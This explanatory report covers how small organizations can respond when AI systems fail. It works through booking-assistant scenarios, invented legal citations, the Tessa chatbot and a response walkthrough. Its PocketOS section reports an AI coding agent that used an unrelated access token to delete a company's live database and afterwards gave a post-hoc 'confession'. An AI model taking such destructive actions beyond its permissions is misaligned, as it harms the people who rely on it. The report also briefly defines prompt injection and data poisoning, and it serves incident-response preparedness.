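# Building incident response capacity for AI failures among small deployers and users

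## What is an AI incident, and who are the small deployers and users?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or loss, or in which someone attacks the system. Incident response is the work of noticing such an event, stopping it, diagnosing it, repairing what broke and learning from it. Large companies often employ people to do this for their computer systems, but a dental practice, corner shop, primary school or small charity usually employs nobody who could. Many of these small organizations use AI systems, mostly built by other companies, and when a system fails, the staff may have little idea what went wrong or whom to call.

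Computer security once had much the same problem. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Over the following decades, governments, universities and companies built institutions to deal with such incidents. A computer emergency response team (CERT, also called a CSIRT) coordinates responses to computer security incidents. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body through which organizations in one sector exchange warnings. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw privately, letting those responsible fix it, and then publishing it. How much of this would apply to AI, and whether it would reach an organization with no experts, depends first on what counts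 as a failure and whom it affects.

### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

Suppose a practice with two dentists and four other staff subscribes to a booking assistant that reads patients' messages in a chat window on the practice's website, checks the calendar and offers appointments. The assistant treats every request as routine, and nobody has noticed. One Friday evening a patient writes that one side of their jaw is swollen and that swallowing hurts. The assistant offers a check-up in three weeks, the patient accepts, and by Sunday the patient is in hospital with a spreading infection.

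*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a reporting system for AI flaws, defines four terms that apply to this case. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. It is the broadest of the four terms and does not require anyone to have been harmed, so the booking assistant had its flaw from the day the practice switched it on. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, here the missed emergency. If the patient had given up on the chat window and telephoned, and a dentist had seen them that evening, the flaw would have been just as bad but there would have been no injury.

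"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term, while security professionals use the second and usually mean threats to software. A safety engineer would call the assistant's failure to recognize urgency a hazard. A security researcher who found that a stranger could get the same assistant to reveal other patients' names would call that a vulnerability. Both are flaws, but the choice of word matters because some reporting channels accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents.

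US standards officials have cut the field a different way. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in May, proposed two categories:

- **AI cybersecurity incidents**, in which AI is the object of an attack. One example is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the system will read, such as a patient's message telling the assistant to list the day's other appointments. Another is data poisoning, or tampering with the data from which a model learns.
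- **AI-induced incidents**, in which misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. A state using several accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations is an example of misuse. A hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact, is an example of malfunction.

The two working definitions set different thresholds. An attack qualifies once it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its information, so a break-in can be an incident before it does any damage. Misuse or malfunction qualifies only after it causes harm, and Raunak and Cihon note that the harms that count may be limited, for instance to national security and public safety. Such a narrow scope could easily exclude harm to one patient at one dental practice.

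A receptionist sometimes cannot tell the two categories apart. If the assistant begins sending patients to the wrong address, the receptionist can see the error but not its cause. It may be an attacker's planted instruction, a bad update or an ordinary error by the model, and each needs a different repair by a different company.

### One booking assistant and the companies behind it

At least five parties stand around a product like this. The arrangement below is typical, though contracts vary a good deal.

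The *user* is the patient, who sees only one conversation. The patient can save a screenshot, stop typing and make a phone call. A user in this position did not choose the product and may not know that it is AI.

The *deployer* is the practice. Its staff can see the calendar, the complaints, and whatever transcripts the control panel displays. They can edit the opening hours and a few settings, and they can switch the assistant off. They are the only people in the chain who can call patients the assistant misdirected. They generally cannot see which model produced an answer, what instructions it received, or whether either has changed recently.

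The *vendor* is the company that built and sells the booking assistant, which runs on someone else's model. Its engineers wrote the standing instructions that the model receives with every message and the code that connects the model to the calendar. If they kept the logs, they can look up which model and version handled a given conversation. They can rewrite the instructions, go back to an earlier version or move to another model, but they usually cannot alter the model itself. They won't know that a patient went to hospital unless the practice tells them. A vendor with five employees can sell to several hundred practices and have nobody who can explain why a model's answers have changed.

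The *hosting company* rents out the servers that run the vendor's software. Its staff see traffic, logins and outages, and they can restart a machine, isolate it or restore a backup. They cannot see whether the assistant gave a patient sensible advice, and their contract does not normally cover checking this.

The *developer* trained the underlying model. Its staff can retrain the model, adjust its safeguards or withdraw a version, and these changes affect many products at once. The developer may hold records of the vendor's requests, but the dental practice is not its customer, and it probably does not know the practice exists. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, the version, how the person reached it, and the location, since local laws differ. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined have a field only for the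 model's name, or leave the other details to free text. The practice manager could supply the location and the brand name of the booking assistant.

The people who know about the harm and those who can remove its cause are thus at opposite ends of the chain, and only the vendor is in regular contact with both. The chain can also be much shorter. In *KI in Unternehmen*, Engels and Scheufen (2026) found that six in ten German industrial firms and related service firms now use AI, up from just under four in ten in 2024, but often only through free tools. A receptionist who pastes patients' messages into a free chatbot has no vendor to call. A person using a chatbot at home has neither a vendor nor a deployer. Longpre and colleagues put the number of people using general-purpose AI in the billions, so such users far outnumber organizations of any size.

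### Who counts as a small deployer

A small deployer is an organization that uses AI in its work and has no staff able to diagnose the AI's failures. The definition is based on expertise because that determines what happens in the first hours after a failure. A four-person software company with one good engineer can read its own logs and isolate the fault, so it falls outside the definition. A charity with three hundred employees meets it if it has an administrator who can restore a server but nobody who can work out why a model has started giving different answers.

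Size and expertise do go together to some extent. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) notes that small and mid-sized firms often lack round-the-clock security monitoring, a mature process for managing vulnerabilities, and dedicated cloud security staff. But nobody counts the people who can diagnose a model, so employee counts from statistical offices have to stand in for expertise.

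The main source for the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) averages the six most recent rounds in the Bureau's release of October 22, 2026. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) reproduces Eurostat's 2024 figures by business size. Some national offices have published newer figures. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier. Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026) includes the German office's breakdown by size. Latvia's breakdown comes from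 Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

| Share of firms using AI | Small firms | Large firms | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to October 2026 | 23.3% (1–4 staff) | 40.7% (250 or more staff) | Willison |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | 73% | Retail-News |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 62.9% | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |
| European Union, 2024 | 11% | 41% | Inzonex |

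Large firms everywhere are more likely to use AI, but most of the firms that use it are small. Koch cites the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99% of EU businesses. If only a tenth of them used AI and every large firm did, the smaller users would still outnumber the large ones by about ten to one. Large firms count for more when we measure AI use by workers instead of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

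The American data also show only a loose relationship between headcount and AI use. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more (23.3%) than firms with five to nine (21.1%) or ten to nineteen (22.1%). Line of business matters at least as much. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives early May rates of 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. For health care and social assistance, the dental practice's sector, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a Census figure of 27.6% for the two weeks to October 4, a little above the 24.6% for all US firms.

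These percentages should be read with some caution because they depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. It then began asking about use in any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. In Europe, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports an EU survey in which 42% of small, medium and mid-sized companies said they use AI or "algorithmic management", a wider category that includes scheduling and staffing software. Most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental. The most common application, reported by 47% of users, was customer service and client relations, which would include a booking assistant.

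The best evidence on preparedness is British and concerns cyber incidents in general. It comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, a UK government survey of businesses and charities conducted between August and December 2025. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, reports that 25% of businesses and 19% of charities had a formal incident response plan, compared with 57% of medium-sized businesses and 76% of large ones. The rate for smaller businesses as a group must therefore be below 25%. These figures are also evidence against using headcount as a test, because about a quarter of large businesses and about half of high-income charities had no formal plan.

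Even the 25% figure probably overstates small firms' readiness for an AI failure, because a plan written for ransomware is unlikely to cover a chat window that gives bad advice. The security company NCC Group reports in *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk and gaps* that only around a quarter of the organizations using, adopting or considering AI had security practices to manage its risks. It also reports that 15% of businesses formally reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further up the supply chain. For the dental practice, the vendor is an immediate supplier, while the hosting company and the developer are further up the chain.

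### Reporting, disclosure and response

People often run three activities together when they talk about handling AI failures.

Reporting means telling an outside body that a failure has happened or could happen. The practice manager might submit a form to a public incident database or write to the vendor. A report adds to what others know, and enough reports may reveal a pattern, but the manager may get only an acknowledgment in return.

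Disclosure concerns the flaw. A researcher who discovers that the booking assistant ignores urgent symptoms tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the finding. The researcher can do this without knowing about the patient in hospital. Done well, disclosure protects every practice that uses the product afterwards.

Response is help for those already affected by the failure. It includes triage (sorting incoming reports by urgency and by who can act on them) and containment (preventing further harm before anyone knows the cause). A body that gives such help directly is a response center. For the dental practice, response would mean that someone competent answers the telephone on Sunday, advises switching the assistant off, helps the staff search the week's transcripts for other patients with swollen jaws, and later advises whether the assistant is safe to turn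 back on. The manager could file a complete report, and the vendor could fix the flaw within days and publish a clear notice, without anyone searching those transcripts.

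## What happens now when their AI fails?

The dental practice is invented, but most of what went wrong there has also happened in real cases. A software firm lost its database, law practices cited court decisions that did not exist, a charity's chatbot gave dangerous advice, and people using chatbots on their own came to harm. The same questions apply to each case: who noticed the failure, who could stop it, who held the records, who helped, and what was missing.

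### PocketOS and the deleted database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, it was using an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) for some of its programming. The agent was a Cursor product that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored PocketOS's database.

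In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it encountered a login credential that did not match. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a command deleting a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything.

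Crane's post and a report for ABC News, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 24 | The agent deletes the volume in the afternoon. Within ten minutes Crane appeals publicly on X to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions. |
| Saturday, April 25 | People arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of them. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup, and Crane spends the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still cannot tell Crane whether it can recover the data. Crane publishes the full story. |
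| Sunday, April 26 | Crane and Cooper make contact, and Railway restores the data within about 30 minutes. |
| Tuesday, April 28 | Railway publishes its own explanation and announces changes. |

Press reports give different dates for the deletion. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) puts it on "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Crane wrote that Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and described April 23 as the day before the incident, so it happened on April 24. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the same date. The recovery date is slightly less certain. Leib puts Crane's announcement on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates it April 27, a Monday, possibly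 because of a time difference.

Accounts of the recovery differ more. The customer has all its data back, according to Railway's Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, had wrongly described three months of data as permanently lost, in line with Crane's belief that the recent backups had gone with the volume. Crane believed this because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site for every customer, and the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor Cooper's statement to ABC News specifies which kind Railway used. Either way, a usable copy existed throughout that Saturday, while the rental firms were working from old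 emails.

Crane noticed the failure almost at once, but nobody could have stopped a nine-second deletion after it began. PocketOS falls outside the definition of a small deployer because it had people who could read code. Crane traced the command and the token within about a day, but he could not look inside Railway's backup system. His customers were worse off because they had not chosen the agent, probably did not know of it, and had only Crane to help them.

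Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken. Newspapers gave this "confession" a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it matches what led to the command. The token's permissions are better evidence, though the two companies partly disagree about them. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

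Public attention probably helped, though nobody can prove it. Crane's long post had more than 6.8 million views by April 30. Crane said that Cooper "stepped in fast" on finding out, yet Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. In the post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper and then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. The repair took half an hour, but it took the rest of the two days to reach someone who could do it.

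Other customers have received less of a response. In May 2026, the Railway user reypetch reported losing several weeks of work and asked whether Railway had an internal copy (*I experienced critical data loss today and need urgent help*, 2026). Ten days later, the only replies were an automated notice opening the thread to the community and one question from a reader. The comparison is imperfect because this user had been on a cheaper plan without backups, and nothing shows that AI caused the loss. Railway's size may help explain why such requests go unanswered. Latent Space's *Railway* (2026) reports that 35 people support three million users, or roughly 86,000 users per employee.

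Railway fixed the flaw for everyone by delaying deletions made through its API for 48 hours, so that customers can undo them. But on the Friday evening, PocketOS had needed someone who knew about the disaster backups and would answer.

### Law practices and invented citations

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting precedents may receive decisions that no court issued. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers for filing a brief full of them (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of court rulings that deal with such material. It had 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 worldwide by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

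The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, but some of the fall may only reflect delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the present total leaves 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently keeps finding old cases, so the counts for recent quarters may also rise.

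Most of the entries are American, partly because US court records are easier to search. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, had counted 1,492 US cases by October 12, of which 587 involved lawyers and 885 people representing themselves. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's separate list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

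The best figures on firm size are a year old. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 50.4% were lawyers practicing alone and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn notes that small practices dominate the American profession, so they would supply most of the cases even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. Charlotin does not record firm size, so updating these shares would require looking up several hundred firms.

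The lawyers rarely noticed the errors themselves; in Pfefferkorn's sample, the opposing side or the court found them. The lawyer could have prevented the harm by looking up each decision before filing, but afterwards could only withdraw and correct the document. Records of what the tool had produced were also too poor for a vendor to repair the product. About four in five of the entries for US lawyer cases that Vaquill counted do not name the AI tool. In one case, *Fletcher v. Experian*, the lawyer named two research products and the court did not establish which had produced the errors.

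Courts mainly respond with penalties. Among US cases involving lawyers that have a dollar figure, Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000, though the largest exceeded $110,000. Clients can also lose money. Charlotin lists a January 2026 case in which an Israeli court refused to award legal costs to the winning side, whose lawyer had cited an invented decision.

A lawyer's actions in the first hours after discovering an AI error can change the outcome. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that candor, delay, concealment and blame shifting often affected how severe the consequences were. In *Fletcher*, the appeals court sanctioned the lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court told lawyers to alert the court and their opponents immediately and to disclose the source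 of the error. This advice is simple enough to give over the phone in five minutes. Many US state bars already run ethics lines where a lawyer might hear it, although their staff do not diagnose software.

Before filing, a small practice can check its citations for free with Citation Lookup, a tool run by the Free Law Project, the US nonprofit that published Hicks's article. The tool finds the decision behind a citation if there is one. The web version checks one citation at a time, but a developer can connect software to a version that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Neither version can check whether a real decision supports the argument, and Hicks says this still takes a careful read.

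### The eating disorders chatbot of 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, announced in early 2023 that it would close its telephone and chat helpline, whose staff had recently voted to form a union. It continued to offer Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies, and the company Cass operated it.

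In late May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tested the chatbot and posted screenshots. Tessa had recommended cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weighing oneself every week, which might be ordinary advice in a diet app but can be dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder. NEDA at first disputed Maxwell's account. After seeing the evidence, it took Tessa offline on May 30, the same week the human helpline closed.

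Cass had added generative AI to the system, so Tessa, which carried NEDA's name, could now write unscripted replies. NEDA's chief executive said the charity had neither known of nor approved the change, while the head of Cass said their contract covered it.

NEDA switched Tessa off within about a day of Maxwell's post. It knew far more about eating disorders than its supplier, Cass, but Cass ran the software and kept the conversation records. Nobody at the charity was routinely testing the replies, so the first effective test came from a member of the public who could recognise bad advice. Taking Tessa offline protected later visitors, but anyone who had already followed its advice needed a person to talk to, and NEDA was then letting go of the people who had done that work.

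### Individuals with nobody to call

People who represent themselves in court account for nearly six in ten of the American citation cases. They are less likely to catch an error than a lawyer in a small practice. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a paper on detecting invented citations, notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can fabricate a case.

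Many judges are lenient when non-lawyers file documents containing AI errors. In Texas, an appeals court found that nearly all the decisions cited in one person's supplemental brief appeared fictitious, but it still considered the appeal on its merits and added a caution. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state courts were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers. But the outcome can still be harsh. In one case Charlotin lists, a person suing the hospital operator Banner Health used ChatGPT and filed one invented decision and one false quotation. The recorded outcome is a recommendation to dismiss the case permanently.

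The person often first learns of the problem from a judge's warning, which comes without help in finding a real precedent. *Who Checks the Citations?* similarly criticizes penalties for coming after the event and leaving the underlying conditions unchanged. Telling people to avoid AI would also put some of them at a serious disadvantage. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes workers facing employers with far greater resources, and mentions plaintiffs and small firms who used AI and won, one of them with a $27.5 million verdict. Law schools including Cornell and Stanford offer preventive help by using AI tools to teach people on low incomes how to run their own cases.

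Outside court, there may be no judge or opponent to notice the failure. WIRED reported in October 2025 that a woman in Salt Lake City had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having delusions, not to take his prescribed medication. She had noticed the problem, but only her son could close the conversation, and the transcripts were in his account and on the developer's servers.

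A relative in this position has several places to turn, each of which covers part of the problem:

- The developer's support desk or in-app report button reaches the company that can see the conversation and change the model. A relative without access to the account may have little to show it.
- A consumer regulator can investigate a company if complaints accumulate. The Federal Trade Commission accepts complaints online, but tells people that it cannot resolve individual ones.
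- A crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, connects the caller to a trained counselor at any hour. The counselor can help the person, but cannot obtain the chatbot's records or alter its behavior.
- A lawsuit can compel a developer to hand over records and pay damages, usually long after the emergency.

Peer support has also emerged. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative became delusional while using a chatbot. The project collects people's accounts and connects them and their families with others who have been through the same thing. Members can recognize a pattern that a doctor may never have seen and can tell a frightened parent which conversations to save. Most members are not clinicians, and they have no more access to the developer's systems than the parent does.

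### Which failures become known

These cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Crane's story spread because it had a nine-second disaster, well-known companies and an apparent confession. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, based its entry on PocketOS on press reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that links to news articles and uses AI to write its summaries. The monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, files the case partly under "Real estate" and reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. A failure that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear in either collection.

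The citation cases are much better documented because an opponent has a reason to check every reference, a judge writes down what happened, and the record is often public. Even so, Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court addressed the matter, and Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were never challenged. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right about invented decisions, which an opponent can expose with a quick search. But Hicks describes errors that are much harder to spot, such as a brief that needlessly concedes a point, and the client may lose without ever learning why.

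A dental practice, shop or primary school has almost nothing like opposing counsel to catch an AI's mistakes. The patient with the swollen jaw and the dentist might both blame the infection on bad luck. A shop owner who finds that a chatbot has been quoting the wrong prices may switch it off and tell nobody, since publicity could drive customers away. Known cases therefore undercount unnoticed and unreported failures at small organizations, and nobody has measured by how much.

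## What does responding to an AI failure involve?

Responding to an AI failure takes eight steps: noticing it, containing it, preserving evidence, diagnosing the cause, repairing it, restoring the service, notifying people and learning from what happened. In practice the steps overlap. A small organization can take some of them alone but needs its vendor for others.

The clinic has eight staff: two doctors, three nurses, two receptionists and a manager. A small vendor supplies the booking assistant on the clinic's website. The assistant also answers simple questions about medicines, using leaflets the clinic uploaded. About fifty conversations a week involve medicines. One Monday, without telling its customers, the vendor switches the assistant to a newer model that did better in the vendor's tests. From then on, about one in fifty of the conversations about medicines contains a dangerous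 answer.

### Noticing and containing the failure

Three weeks later, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, calls about large bruises. The patient has been taking ibuprofen for back pain because the assistant's reply was that it would be fine. The nurse who answers knows the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, so she tells the patient to stop the ibuprofen and come in at once. She needs no knowledge of AI to do this, and no part of the response is more urgent.

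The vendor has had no warning, because it watches for outages and the assistant has been running normally. Microsoft warns on its security blog that organizations without AI-specific monitoring may first hear of a failure from social media or customer complaints. The clinic could shorten the delay somewhat by reading transcripts, but a nurse who read ten of the fifty each week would have only about an 18% chance per week of seeing a dangerous answer. The vendor is better placed to notice a failure if it has hundreds of clinics as customers and somebody compares their complaints. Similarly, the general US guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), says that a service provider may detect an attack sooner than any one customer.

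The manager now switches the assistant off. Microsoft advises stopping the harm before investigating, and tries to reduce active harm within the first hour. A vendor has less disruptive options, such as going back to the previous model or blocking questions about medicines while bookings continue, but the clinic's control panel has only an on/off switch.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates an AI system on observability (how far people can see what the system is doing and why) and controllability (how far they can limit the damage, ideally by stopping only the faulty part). An organization that can control a system but not observe it tends to take excessive measures, because it cannot tell which part to stop. The clinic is in this position, but excessive measures do little harm there because the receptionists can take bookings by telephone.

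They may have to do so for weeks. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation for In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, Brennen (2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take that long. Brennen therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan, describing what to do with the system in the meantime, before it goes into use. For the clinic, this means knowing how to turn the system off and having enough people to answer the phones for a month.

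### Preserving the evidence

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends making forensic copies before containment. A clinic should not leave a dangerous assistant running while the manager works out how to export its records. But a receptionist can photograph the screen in a minute, and switching a product off does not usually erase its transcripts. Canceling the subscription might erase them, which is one reason to choose containment measures that can be undone, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises.

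The manager then exports the last few weeks of transcripts, writes down when each event happened, and emails the vendor asking it to keep its own records. The email is easy to forget but may matter most, because many systems delete logs on a schedule. The original reply is especially valuable because, as CoSAI points out, a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and instructions. An investigator without the original may never see that output again.

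*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. It also notes that developers and deployers may hold records that nobody else has. When the deployer is small, the vendor holds most of the deployer's share of those records. The table below shows what each kind of evidence could settle at the clinic. Its last column describes common arrangements, but contracts differ.

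| Evidence | What it could settle | Can the clinic normally get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What the patient asked and what the assistant answered | Usually, if the product keeps transcripts |
| Hidden instructions (the vendor's standing instructions, or "system prompt") | Whether the vendor's rules on medicines changed, or were always too loose | Rarely, as vendors tend to treat them as confidential |
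| Model version and date of any change | Whether the errors began with the new model | Often only by asking |
| Retrieved documents | Which leaflet the assistant used, and whether someone had altered it | The leaflets, yes; the record of which one the assistant used, usually not |
| Tool calls (requests to other software) | Whether the assistant looked up the patient's prescriptions, and what came back | Completed bookings, yes; failed lookups, usually not |
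| Permissions | Whether the assistant could read the prescription list at all | The access that the clinic granted, yes; the account behind each call, usually not |

The clinic can therefore prove that the assistant gave bad advice, but it has very little evidence to explain why. If a lookup failed, for example, the assistant would answer without the patient's prescriptions, and the clinic couldn't tell this apart from a bad model. Permissions also deserve more attention than they usually get. PocketOS, for instance, discovered that a token could do far more than its owner knew. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, recommends recording the identity used for each tool call, so that investigators can tell whether someone managed the agent's access badly or the agent got around the controls.

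Keeping all this conflicts with privacy, particularly in health care. Microsoft notes that minimal logging and short retention, though sensible defaults, leave investigators with less of the record they need, and that organizations should settle this trade-off before an incident. As a compromise, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either the prompts with personal details removed, or a hash (a short code computed from the text) together with the time, user and model. The redacted text is much more useful for the clinic, because a hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but doesn't show what a patient asked.

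### Diagnosing a fault that comes and goes

The manager sends the vendor the transcript. An engineer there tests the assistant in twenty conversations about medicines, gets sensible answers in all of them, and replies that the vendor cannot reproduce the problem. The engineer has been honest and reasonably careful, but the result is very weak evidence that the assistant is working properly.

If the fault appears in 1 conversation in 50, each test has a 98% chance of looking fine. The chance that twenty tests in a row all look fine is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 67%. So two times out of three, the engineer would see nothing wrong even though the fault was still there. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineer needs enough tests to bring the probability of a clean run below 5%, and this takes 149. Rarer faults are much worse:

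| How often the fault appears | Chance that 20 tests all look fine | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 10 | 12% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 149 |
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

At two minutes each, 149 conversations take about five hours, and someone who knows about medicines has to read the answers. A vendor can automate the conversations, but using another model to grade the answers adds errors.

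The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what patients write, and often they don't. Suppose the assistant nearly always answers correctly when asked directly whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The patient in this case had mentioned warfarin at the start, spent six messages rescheduling an appointment, and only then asked about back pain. An engineer could ask the direct question a thousand times without seeing this failure.

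The engineer can use the saved transcript to replay the whole conversation, with the same hidden instructions and leaflets, instead of hoping to come across a similar failure. If that conversation goes wrong half the time, five replays have a 97% chance of showing the failure at least once. A vendor that has deleted its logs has to do a great deal of testing that the transcript could have replaced.

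Showing that the new model is responsible is harder still. Suppose the engineer runs 149 varied conversations on each model and gets three dangerous answers from the new one and none from the old. If both models were equally prone to the error, three such answers would all come from the new model about one time in eight. The vendor should run more tests before it blames the new model, but it can go back to the old one in the meantime.

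In this story, the replays eventually reveal a combination of causes. The vendor had always given the model hidden instructions to answer questions about medicines from the clinic's leaflets. The back pain leaflet recommends ibuprofen, but the warning about warfarin is in a different leaflet. The old model generally sent anyone who had mentioned another prescription to a nurse, while the new one more often answers from whichever leaflet it has retrieved. Microsoft describes this as typical of AI incidents, where an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding one defect.

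It also makes it easy for each company to deny fault. CoSAI wrote in May 2026 that when an AI system causes harm, the finger-pointing "starts almost immediately". The Japan AI Safety Institute describes an imaginary call center whose AI starts promising free returns after an attacker tampers with a list of common questions. The developer replies that its model is working normally, the company that adapted the model finds nothing odd in its logs, and the customer stops using AI without learning the cause. At the clinic, the developer could also say that its model was working normally, the vendor could say that its instructions had not changed, and both would be right.

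### Repairing, restoring, notifying and learning

The vendor's quickest repair is to go back to the old model, if the developer still offers it. The vendor can also rewrite the hidden instructions so that any question about combining medicines goes to a nurse. The clinic can add the warfarin warning to the back pain leaflet. Only the developer can change how the model itself behaves, and it may take months or decline, since the model did roughly what the instructions asked. The clinic does not need the developer's help if the vendor's repair is good enough.

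The manager cannot judge whether the repair worked from the vendor's message saying so. Twenty clean tests after the repair are no more convincing than twenty before it, and Microsoft recommends sustained testing and monitoring in varied conditions over a single pass. A cautious manager would bring back bookings first. Questions about medicines could return later, with a nurse approving each reply before the patient sees it, if the product allows that. At fifty conversations a week, the nurse would need about three weeks to check 149 conversations. Many clinics would decide at this point that the assistant should not answer questions about medicines at all. This is a good repair, and a clinic can often make it without understanding the fault.

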